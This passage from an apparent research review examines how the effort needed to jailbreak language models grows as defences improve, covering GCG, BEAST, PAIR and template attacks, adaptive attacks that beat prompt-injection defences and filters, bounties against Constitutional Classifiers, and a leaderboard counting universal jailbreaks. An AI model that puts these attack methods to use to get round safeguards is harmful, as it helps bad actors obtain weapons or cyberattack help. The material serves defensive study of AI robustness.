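Here Φ is the normal distribution function, and the term *a* rises with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The factor γₛ measures how strongly training has concentrated models in the safe region, compared with choosing the probabilities at random. A larger share of harmful answers or a stronger attacker moves the bound towards 1.

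Good safety training lowers the bound. If the expression in square brackets is 0.001 and γₛ is 1,000, the bound is zero, and for a larger γₛ it is negative and rules nothing out. The theorem shows that jailbreaks are likely unless training concentrates the model strongly in the safe region, which is what safety training tries to do. Su and colleagues also assume that training leaves harmful answers possible, and they cite experiments in which changing the sampling settings brought such answers back.

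The bound is a probability over the models that training might have produced, not the chance that one attempt works. It rests on the assumption that the attacker can find good queries, and it doesn't include the effort of finding them. Su and colleagues point out that even after finding one, the attacker needs about 1/p calls to collect a single harmful answer, which is the inverse law again. Defence can still help even if jailbreaks are "unavoidable". A change that Su and colleagues made to safety training, based on the theory, cut the average success rate of eleven kinds of attack on one benchmark from 42% to 37%.

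### Short training against long attacks

In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that training on short adversarial strings can be enough to defend a model against much longer ones. They studied attacks that add a string of M tokens to the end of a harmful request, and concluded that the length of the training strings only needs to be proportional to √M. If the attacker makes the string four times as long, the defender has to double the length used in training. On this measure, the defender's burden grows more slowly than the attacker's, which is the reverse of what Kirchner described.

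Fu and colleagues' proof applies to a much simpler system than a chatbot. They analysed a one-layer linear transformer that learns to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt, and they replaced the true training objective with an upper bound that is easier to handle. They proved that error under attack stays below a limit, part of which does not shrink however long the training strings are.

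They also trained five language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on strings of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with strings of up to 120. Training on 20 tokens reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every case and took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50 tokens. For the attack used in training, the success rate rose with the ratio of √M to the training length, with correlations above 0.7 for all five models. For the four other suffix attacks, the correlation was strong on some models and absent on others, in some cases because training had already reduced the success rate almost to zero.

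Training on longer strings did not always help when the attacker changed methods. In one other method, a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose. This attack's success rate against the open model Vicuna-7B was 84% before adversarial training, 42% after training on 20-token strings and 55% after training on 50-token strings.

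## How does automated attack success grow with computing power?

Those theorems leave out how much computation the search takes, but researchers can measure it when a program does the searching. The program runs the target model repeatedly, and each run takes a known number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Counting FLOPs lets researchers compare very different attacks. In the most detailed study to do so, success grew with computing power in a way that makes each tenfold cut in success probability multiply the FLOPs an attacker needs, rather than only add to them as it would under the logarithmic claim.

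### Straight lines in log-odds

That study comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters from two families, the older Pythia and Alibaba's more capable Qwen2.5. Most of the models served as classifiers for questions such as whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, or which of two chatbot replies was less harmful. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so scoring it didn't require judging whether an output was harmful. In one further test, the researchers gave harmful requests to chat versions of Qwen2.5.

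All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the input. The simplest is blind sampling, which tries random strings until one works. BEAST builds a string one token at a time and keeps the most promising beginnings. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. Howe and colleagues ran the attacks separately on each input and recorded the share of inputs on which they succeeded as the computing budget grew.

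Against the logarithm of computing power, the log-odds of success rose in a nearly straight line:

log₁₀[S/(1 − S)] = a × log₁₀ C + b

Here S is the attack success rate and C is the computing power spent per input. The slope a determines how fast success rises with spending, and b sets the height of the line. In an appendix, Howe and colleagues work out what the formula implies at each end. When S is small, it is almost the same as the odds, so

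S ≈ 10ᵇ × Cᵃ

This is a power law, so doubling the computing power doubles the success rate if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. Once attacks have succeeded on nearly every input, the share of inputs not yet jailbroken shrinks in proportion to C⁻ᵃ, the same kind of decline as in Best-of-N jailbreaking.

Blind sampling can't produce a slope above 1 at low success rates, because N attempts raise the chance of success at most N-fold. A steeper slope means later steps build on earlier ones.

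### The price of a tenfold cut

Suppose a defender cuts the prefactor 10ᵇ tenfold and leaves the slope alone. At any small budget, attacks now succeed a tenth as often. To get back to the old success rate, the attacker must make Cᵃ ten times larger, which means multiplying C by

10^(1/a)

The table shows how this compounds for three illustrative slopes. The last row shows the logarithmic law for an attacker whose budget grows by its original amount with each cut.

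| | One tenfold cut | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 100 times the original budget | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| a = 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| a = 2 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| Logarithmic law | 2 times | 3 times | 4 times |

A slope of 1 gives the inverse law, and a slope of 2 gives the power law with k = ½. With a slope of 0.5, the attacker's effort grows faster than under the inverse law as success probability falls. Slopes that shallow can arise when inputs differ in difficulty, as they did in Best-of-N jailbreaking.

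The logarithmic law would also produce a different graph. If each tenfold cut added the same amount of computing power, the log-odds would rise in a straight line against C and curve upwards ever more steeply against the logarithm of C. FAR.AI's lines hardly curve. Gleave (2024), one of the researchers, also described them as straight in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on an early version of the work.

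This is good but not conclusive evidence against the logarithmic claim for these attacks. The GCG runs stopped at 128 steps, a roughly hundredfold range, and Howe and colleagues warn that some of their fitted lines "can be deceiving". The lines also average over many inputs and, as with blind repetition, an average can follow a power law even when no single input does. The formula therefore predicts the compute needed to restore a success rate across a set of inputs better than the compute needed to break any one of them.

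### Lower lines and flatter lines

Howe and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced GCG's success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and to below 5% with further rounds.

In one of their examples, an attacker who used a millionth of a Pythia model's original training compute on an email could fool the spam filter half the time before adversarial training. After a little adversarial training, the same amount of compute worked less than 10% of the time, so the odds of success fell at least ninefold. As a rough estimate, if the slope stayed the same, returning to 50% would take at least nine times the compute with a slope of 1, three times with a slope of 2, and 81 times with a slope of 0.5. The adversarial training used ten times as much compute as the original attack on one email, which seems worthwhile for the defender because training once protects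 every email.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Among models without safety training, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost all film reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger models tended to have flatter lines, which can matter more than lower ones. If the slope drops from 1 to 0.5, every later tenfold cut takes a hundred times the computing power instead of ten times. But size made little difference to GCG's slope when the task was to compare passwords or word lengths, and BEAST's success rose faster against larger models on spam.

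For each model, Howe and colleagues also plotted the computing power an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against the computing power already used for adversarial training, on logarithmic axes. Every line had a slope below 1, so doubling the computing power used for training less than doubled the amount the attacker needed. With a slope of one half, for instance, ten times as much training would mean the attacker needed 3.2 times as much computing power.

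This favours the attacker, but it doesn't confirm Kirchner's aside, because each tenfold increase in training still multiplies the compute the attacker needs. For the attacker's compute to grow only linearly while the defender's grows exponentially, the lines would have to flatten towards a slope of zero. Gleave said in his talk that in the early results, doubling the training doubled the compute an attack needed, though the defender was using orders of magnitude more. The published trend is a little worse for the defender at any one model size. Larger models shifted the lines in the defender's favour, and Howe and colleagues think defence could win in the long run if that continues.

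These computing requirements apply to the attack used in training. When the attacker inserted the string near the end of the text instead of right at the end, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When the string came at the start, no model was reliably protected. An attacker who finds such a gap does not need the extra computing power.

Howe and colleagues ran a test similar to Kirchner's pairing of random failures with deliberate search. They trained models only against random strings, then attacked them with GCG. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and the training helped larger models even less. This training presumably makes random attempts fail far more often, but GCG's guided search still broke most inputs. A plot of the compute GCG needed against the success rate of random strings might therefore have been nearly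 flat.

### What a jailbreak costs in computing power

FAR.AI studied mostly classifiers, although its first results on chat models looked similar. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) similarly measured jailbreak success on chat models against computing power. They ran three attacks on ten models, with up to ten steps for each of the 200 harmful requests in HarmBench. GCG used the most computing power per step, because each step tests 128 candidate strings on the target. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request after seeing the target's reply. JailBroken, which used the least computing power, puts the request into a template chosen at random from eight.

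The table shows the average computing power per request, in trillions of operations, at which half the requests had succeeded.

| Target model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 521 | 80 | 41 |
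| Tulu 3, after final reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

GCG needed twenty times as much compute against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one, while JailBroken, which uses templates, needed only 2.8 times as much. An attacker who is free to choose will use JailBroken, so the compute they need rises only 2.8-fold. A defence can therefore sharply reduce the measured success rate of one attack while adding little to attackers' effort, because they switch to another attack that already needed less compute.

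Most of GCG's twentyfold rise also comes from model size. The larger model has roughly fifteen times as many parameters, so each test of a candidate string takes roughly fifteen times as many operations. The remaining factor of about 1.3 reflects the larger model's extra resistance.

The totals are more reliable as a ranking than as absolute amounts of computation. The formula and text lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues give imply that a single call to the model that judges the answers should take about 29 trillion operations, more than several of the totals in the table. Most of these models were also jailbroken within ten steps, so the study covers easy targets and can't show how the required computation grows when success falls to one in a thousand or one in a million.

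More training did not always make models harder to break. Tulu 3 was hardest to break after it had learned from example answers, and both later training stages made it easier. Extra safety training for Qwen3-4B lowered PAIR's success rate after ten steps from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training prompts, which were in natural language, unlike GCG's strings.

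The computing power needed also depended on the kind of harm. Against the safety-trained Qwen3-4B, JailBroken needed about five times as much to reach 50% success on harassment as on cybercrime. For cybercrime and illegal activities, its success rate rose more per operation against the safety-trained model than against the original. An average over all requests would hide how much less computing power an attacker needs to get help with cybercrime.

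Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, used the same measure to compare four families of attack: optimisation methods such as gradient search, repeated rewriting by a language model, sampling many candidates and selecting among them, and genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine prompts. Rewriting and other prompting methods tended to achieve the most success for the computing power used. To find out why, the researchers started different attacks from the same point and compared their next moves, and the prompting methods made more progress. Misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other harms.

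Wang and colleagues fitted their results with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. In its simplest form, such a curve is

S = S_max × (1 − e^(−C/τ))

where S_max is the highest success rate the attack can reach and τ sets how much computing power it needs. At first, S grows in proportion to C. If a defence raises τ tenfold, the attacker needs ten times the computing power to reach any given success rate, which is the inverse law again.

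Near the ceiling, each additional 2.3τ of computing power cuts the attacker's remaining distance to the ceiling tenfold, against a fixed defence. Kirchner's law also has a constant increment per tenfold cut, but it describes the extra effort an attacker needs when the defence improves.

No amount of computing power takes the attack beyond the ceiling, so an attacker who wants a higher success rate needs a different attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues found something similar when they used GCG to find strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on the larger Qwen3-8B. Success rose quickly, then stalled at about 15%. Searching on a small model takes little compute, but longer searches did not make up for the differences between the two models.

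### A more capable attacker

Two attackers with the same computing budget can get very different results if one uses it better. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) measures this by testing more than 500 pairs of attacker and target language models. In each attack, one model tries to talk the other into answering, much as a person would.

Success followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, in the capability gap between the two models. The researchers scored each model on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and took the gap g to be the attacker's log-odds of a correct answer minus the target's. In the median fit across targets,

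log-odds of success = 1.73 × g − 0.79

with natural logarithms. An attacker as capable as its target succeeds about 31% of the time. An attacker that scores 60% on the test succeeds about 8% of the time against a target that scores 80%, and with the scores reversed it succeeds about 71% of the time. A stronger method of attack shifted the curve and made it steeper. Some Llama models were outliers, so the gap isn't the only thing that matters.

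This formula has the same form as FAR.AI's, but uses the attacker model's odds of a correct answer on the test instead of computing power. To offset a tenfold cut in the odds of a jailbreak, the model's odds on the test must rise by a factor of 10^(1/1.73), or about 3.8. An attacker using a model that scores 60% would need to replace it with one that scores about 85%.

The cost of a replacement depends on whether someone has already built a better model. If one is free to download, the attacker can recover from a tenfold cut in p within an afternoon. If none exists, few attackers could afford to train one. Effort then grows in jumps that depend on general AI progress, which no smooth function of p describes well. The same curve implies that attackers whose ability stays fixed will succeed less often as target models improve. According to the paper's abstract, traditional prompt engineering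 may stop working once target models are more capable than the people testing them.

A better attack can also change the type of curve, as the added text did for weaker models in Halder and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who fits a line to one method's results and extrapolates may overestimate the computing power needed to break a model, because a better method can follow a different line.

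### Defences tested against old attacks

Switching methods can greatly increase an attacker's success rate. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. The original evaluations had typically used a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and put substantial resources into improving them. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

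Two defences tell the model to focus on the user's instructions and ignore any that an attacker has hidden in a document. Known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist hidden instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with known attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. Against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to prevent jailbreaks, the search succeeded on every HarmBench request. It also got past three of four separate filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

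Keeping the defence secret did not help much either. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task and checks whether it takes the same suspicious actions. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without being designed for it, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked.

For MetaSecAlign, the odds of success rose more than a thousandfold. On one of FAR.AI's lines with a slope of 1, that would take more than a thousand times the computing power. But Nasr and colleagues replaced the attack rather than running the old one with more computing power, and the 2% success rate applied only to the old attack. For defences based on instructions to the model, they found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without the defence. These defences had lowered p for the prompts on a list but changed little else.

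This could easily produce false support for the logarithmic claim. A graph could plot the success rate of known attacks against the effort of an adaptive attacker. Each new defence would cut the success rate by a factor of ten or more but barely change the attacker's effort. The graph would show defence improving exponentially and offence improving slightly, but only because the success rate measured how well each defence had memorised old attacks.

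Nasr and colleagues can't say how much the effort rose, because they set no limit on computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and they argue that one which falls to a cluster of processors within 24 hours offers no true security. Ehghaghi and colleagues think perfect robustness is the wrong goal, and that defenders should instead aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers. Both positions are reasonable for different threats. A day on a cluster would deter a casual attacker, but not a well-funded group or anyone who can copy the finished attack.

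Some of the attacks also had help that outsiders may lack. In the tests of filters, for example, the search had access to the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, much as Redwood's contractors did. But the automated attacks were not the strongest available. On a selected set of cases, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in an online competition collectively succeeded every time. Even the adaptive figures may therefore understate what a determined attacker can do.

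### Does thinking longer make attacks more expensive?

The defences so far change a model before anyone uses it. Developers can also spend more computing power on each answer by letting a reasoning model write more intermediate steps before it replies. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this protects two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The experiments varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources separately. Depending on the attack, those resources were the length of a misleading prompt, the number of attempts, the number of optimisation steps or the number of hostile instructions planted on a web page.

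In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while the attacker tried to make it answer 42, or the right answer plus one. The attacks usually succeeded less often when the model reasoned for longer, and in many cases their success rate approached zero. The researchers had not trained the models on these attacks, but longer reasoning seemed to help them follow a clear rule.

More reasoning gave less protection against requests that resemble real jailbreaks. Rules about harmful content leave room for interpretation, and a program that kept rewording the request often found a version that the model could answer without clearly breaking any rule. More reasoning did not close these loopholes. Zaremba and colleagues also describe a new kind of attack meant to make the model reason less, which would remove the protection altogether.

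Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested again whether longer reasoning makes models harder to attack, using twelve open reasoning models with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored hidden instructions about 35% of the time at the smallest budget and 75% at the largest. Over the same range, the rate at which it kept a secret rose from about 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning made little difference to how models handled plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

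Against hidden instructions, QwQ-32B used a reasoning budget 160 times larger to cut the attacker's odds about 5.6-fold. If the same trend continued, a tenfold cut would take about 900 times as much reasoning. The developer would also have to run this extra reasoning for every answer, including answers to harmless questions, whereas adversarial training takes the same amount of computation however many people use the model.

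Longer reasoning can even help the attacker if the reasoning is visible. Wu and colleagues checked whether the reasoning itself followed hidden instructions or revealed secrets. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in which the reasoning did not follow hidden instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning budget grew. They attribute this to the same effect that makes blind repetition work, since each token is another chance for something harmful to appear. Longer visible reasoning therefore gives the attacker more chances within a single attempt.

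Hiding the reasoning removes much of this risk, but a model that uses tools while it reasons can still take a harmful action before its final answer, and attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that the benefits of extra reasoning vary so much because it helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In tests that included attacks on images, simple reasoning strategies greatly improved models that were already fairly robust. Less robust models benefited only when the researchers weakened the attack, which kept the inputs closer to the models' training data. If this is right, extra reasoning amplifies the benefit of earlier adversarial training but can't replace it. The same amount of extra reasoning could then considerably increase the effort needed to attack one model and barely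 change it for another.

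## How long do human red-teamers take to break deployed safeguards?

Skilled people have sometimes needed only ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for a leading AI model. In other tests, large groups worked for thousands of hours in total and found none. The results vary partly because safeguards differ greatly and partly because testers measure effort differently. Some count the time one expert takes to succeed, while others add up the hours of everyone who took part, including the many who failed.

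### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert broke the first in ten minutes by finding and applying a publicly known attack. The second took more than seven hours, and the expert had to invent a new attack. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the two attacks worked about equally well. The institute estimates that the effort required increased about fortyfold and expects that a novice would take far longer.

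The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The jailbroken systems reliably gave forbidden information, and their answers were close in accuracy to those of a similar model without safeguards.

The two times measure different kinds of work. The ten minutes were spent reusing an attack that somebody else had discovered, and they exclude the time that person spent discovering it. If the discovery had taken five hours, the effort of inventing an attack would have risen by only about 40% between the two models. The second developer had made the public attack useless, which matters a great deal in practice, but much of the fortyfold rise may just be the difference between copying an attack and inventing one.

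Luck also affects these times, since each comes from a single test. If both models were equally hard to break, with the same constant chance of success in every hour, their search times would still differ by a factor of 40 or more about one time in twenty. The institute also gave no success rate for random attempts on either model, so the hours can't be compared with a success probability p.

The time it takes to jailbreak a model can depend on the type of request. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk about his team's work at the institute, Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful ones. For recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

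He attributed the improvement mainly to investment in defences such as separate classifiers, and much less to the models becoming more capable. In a public competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan AI, a model's score on a hard science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). Capability mattered far more in the experiments with over 500 pairs of attacker and target models, but the attackers in those experiments were language models rather than people, as in the competition.

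### A bounty and a public contest

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example of that investment. They are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model uses the rules to write training examples, and Anthropic trains classifiers on those examples to screen Claude's inputs and outputs.

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype over two months. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The group included academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. To win the full $15,000, a participant needed a single method that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each at least half as detailed as an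 unguarded model's answer.

In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public access for a week to a version that screened for chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, gives the results.

| | Bounty on the prototype | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| People | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours in total | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242–7,417) | about 3,700 |
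| Questions one method had to answer | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Sharma and colleagues estimated how long the bounty's participants worked rather than timing them directly. They divided the usage logs into short blocks of time, counted the blocks in which each person used the system, and adjusted the total using hours that some participants reported. They warn that the self-reports may have inflated the estimate, and their headline figure is a more cautious "over 3,000" hours.

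Participants in the bounty submitted 113 reports. Nine reports included answers to more than six of the ten questions in half the detail of an unguarded model, but none included more than five answers that matched that model's full detail. Over 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, and four included an answer to the hardest. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the best reports had mostly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that gained points through volume.

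One report did seem to answer everything, but a software error had let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. The researchers did not count the report because they were testing the classifiers, though the bug would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its record comes from a filter that no company could have deployed in a product. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

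In the public demonstration, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline universal.

### What no success in 4,720 hours means

A test without a success can't show that the success rate is zero, but it can limit how high the rate is. Suppose universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate of λ per hour of work. The chance of finding none in T hours is

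e^(−λT)

If red-teamers find jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that they find none in T hours is e^(−λT). This probability falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so if T hours pass without a success, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T per hour.

For the bounty, the upper limit of 3/4,720 per hour is about one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. If the true total was 3,242 hours, the low end of the interval, the limit rises to one per 1,080 hours. The demonstration's single success in 3,700 hours is consistent with any rate from about one per 660 hours to one per 146,000, so the two results don't show which version was stronger.

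The calculation treats every hour as equally productive, although attackers differ enormously in skill. If two of the 183 participants could each find a universal jailbreak in 50 hours on average, and the others never would, there would be about a 35% chance that both experts failed in the roughly 26 hours each participant worked. The bounty would then report zero successes. The limit of one per 1,570 hours would be correct for the group as a whole, but it would greatly understate the success rate of the two experts, who matter most.

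The size of a prize also affects how long people keep trying. Someone who values an hour at $50 and expects a one-in-ten chance of winning $15,000 has a financial reason to work for up to 30 hours but no longer. If every participant reasoned this way, a defence that takes 300 hours to break would look unbreakable. Anthropic first ran the public demonstration without a prize, then offered awards of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and the first complete success came on the sixth. The money may have contributed, although three more days of practice would have helped anyway.

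Real attacks should take longer than the times in the table, for two reasons. Bounty participants learned which of their answers had met the standard, and the public demonstration graded answers automatically, whereas someone who wanted a chemical weapon would have to find out whether an answer was right by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but it could update a deployed system as soon as it noticed an attack.

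### Did hours grow faster than success rates fell?

Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the bounty's prompts with and without classifiers. About 14% succeeded against Claude's ordinary safety training alone, and 0.5% succeeded with the prototype classifiers added, a 28-fold fall. The 14% is low because participants had often changed the questions so much that the answers no longer counted. Even against a model with no safety training, only about 16% succeeded. In a separate test on synthetic attacks about chemical weapons, the later classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, or about 20-fold.

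The corresponding increase in hours is harder to estimate because nobody timed the same people against the same model without classifiers. Sharma and colleagues note that well-known universal jailbreaks work on models without such classifiers, so the UK institute's ten minutes is a reasonable baseline.

The success rate fell 20-fold. If attacker time had grown in proportion from the starting ten minutes, a universal jailbreak would have taken three to five hours. The public demonstration took 3,700 combined hours to produce one, and even the bottom of the statistical range, about 660 hours, is roughly 4,000 times the starting time.

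Combined hours overstate what a single attacker needs. Participants in the demonstration averaged 11 hours each, and if the winning team spent about that long, its effort was still about 65 times the starting ten minutes. Whether we use the combined hours or the average, effort probably grew by a larger factor than the success rate fell, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Kirchner's claim.

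A logarithmic law could still fit these two points, as it could any two. But a 20-fold cut is only 1.3 tenfold cuts, so the constant amount added by each tenfold cut would have to be large, at least 500 combined hours.

Later improvements won't necessarily add as much time, because part of this jump, like the one in the UK institute's record, came from forcing attackers to invent a method instead of copying a public one, which can happen only once. The success rates also come from fixed lists of prompts, while the hours come from people who could try new approaches.

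### Four generations of classifiers

A series of systems tested in a similar way would be more informative than one jump. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four:

- **Last generation:** separate classifiers for the input and the output.
- **Exchange classifier:** one classifier that reads the answer together with the question.
- **Two-stage system:** a cheap classifier that screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one.
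- **Production system:** the same arrangement, with a first stage that reads the protected model's own internal activity and costs almost nothing to run.

The production system refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

Participants again attacked through a bounty programme, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

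| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 27 hours (average of four universal jailbreaks) |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 100 hours (one universal jailbreak) |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 33 hours (average, none universal) |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 30 hours (one, not universal) |

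Between the first row and the last, the rate of discoveries fell 3.7-fold, while the discovery time rose only from 27 hours to 30. This resembles Kirchner's pattern, but it could also arise because discovery times include only the people who succeeded. Someone who would have needed 300 hours but gave up after 40 is left out. If most people give up after about 40 hours, the recorded times will stay below 40 however strong the defence becomes.

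Participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, sending about 114 queries an hour, and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the same pace, the queries against the previous generation would have taken about 6,100 hours, or 470 hours per vulnerability. By this estimate, total effort per discovery rose 3.7-fold.

That agreement is not evidence for the inverse law, because the discovery rate is the reciprocal of effort per discovery. Testing the law would require a separate measure of p, such as the success rate of the same random prompts against all four systems.

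Even the improvement is uncertain. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is weaker still for universal jailbreaks, where the expected number is 1.1 and there would be none about a third of the time. But people attacking the two newest systems had practice questions, scoring guides and larger rewards for universal methods. These should have made them more effective, so the raw counts may understate the progress.

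Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK institute later reported a successful automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers, so estimates based on human hours may greatly overstate the effort needed by an attacker with such a tool.

### The same attacks on four companies' models

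Companies recruit their own testers and set their own questions, which makes the testers' hours hard to compare across companies. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same set of attacks against models from four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. A program put together 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand.

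The researchers tested these on requests about chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of the five areas. The costs below are for random search. The figure for the two strongest models comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower limit because no attack on them succeeded.

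| Model | Universal among 1,000 random | Universal among 500 chosen by the expert | Cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

These results come close to what Kirchner remembered, a success rate for random attacks paired with a measure of how well a person does by choosing deliberately. The random success rate was 6.3% against Grok 4.5 and 1.8% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 3.5-fold drop. An attacker picking from the expert's list would need 1.3 combinations on average against Grok and 2.2 against Gemini, or 1.7 times as many, so effort has so far grown more slowly than the random success rate has fallen.

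The pattern does not hold for the two strongest models. None of the expert's 500 combinations worked. The rule of three, used earlier for hours, also applies to attempts, so the success rate is probably below 3/500, which means a success would take at least 167 combinations on average. Between Grok and Gemini, effort rose by about 1.6 combinations per tenfold cut. At that pace, going from 2.2 combinations to 167 would take about a hundred tenfold cuts. It seems far more likely that the stronger safeguards blocked the whole family of attacks at once, and that the expert's experience with it stopped being useful.

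This calculation is rough because the expert's list was not a random sample of what experts can do. It also doesn't settle whether effort grew faster or slower than the inverse law predicts, because the random success rate against the two strongest models could be just under 0.3% or zero.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. They write that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stall. The $14,000 is therefore a lower limit for only one kind of search, and another kind might cost less.

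The automatic graders also missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks in a sample of responses checked by people. If they missed the same share everywhere, a combination would have had to work on about 98% of requests to score above 75%, so one that worked on 90% of requests might not have counted as universal.

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also showed no universal jailbreaks. Progress was uneven among models with weaker safeguards. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas.

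### Was Claude Fable 5 broken within days?

A month before FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, people were arguing over whether anyone had broken it. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, with classifiers meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Within days, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator published what he said was a bypass. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

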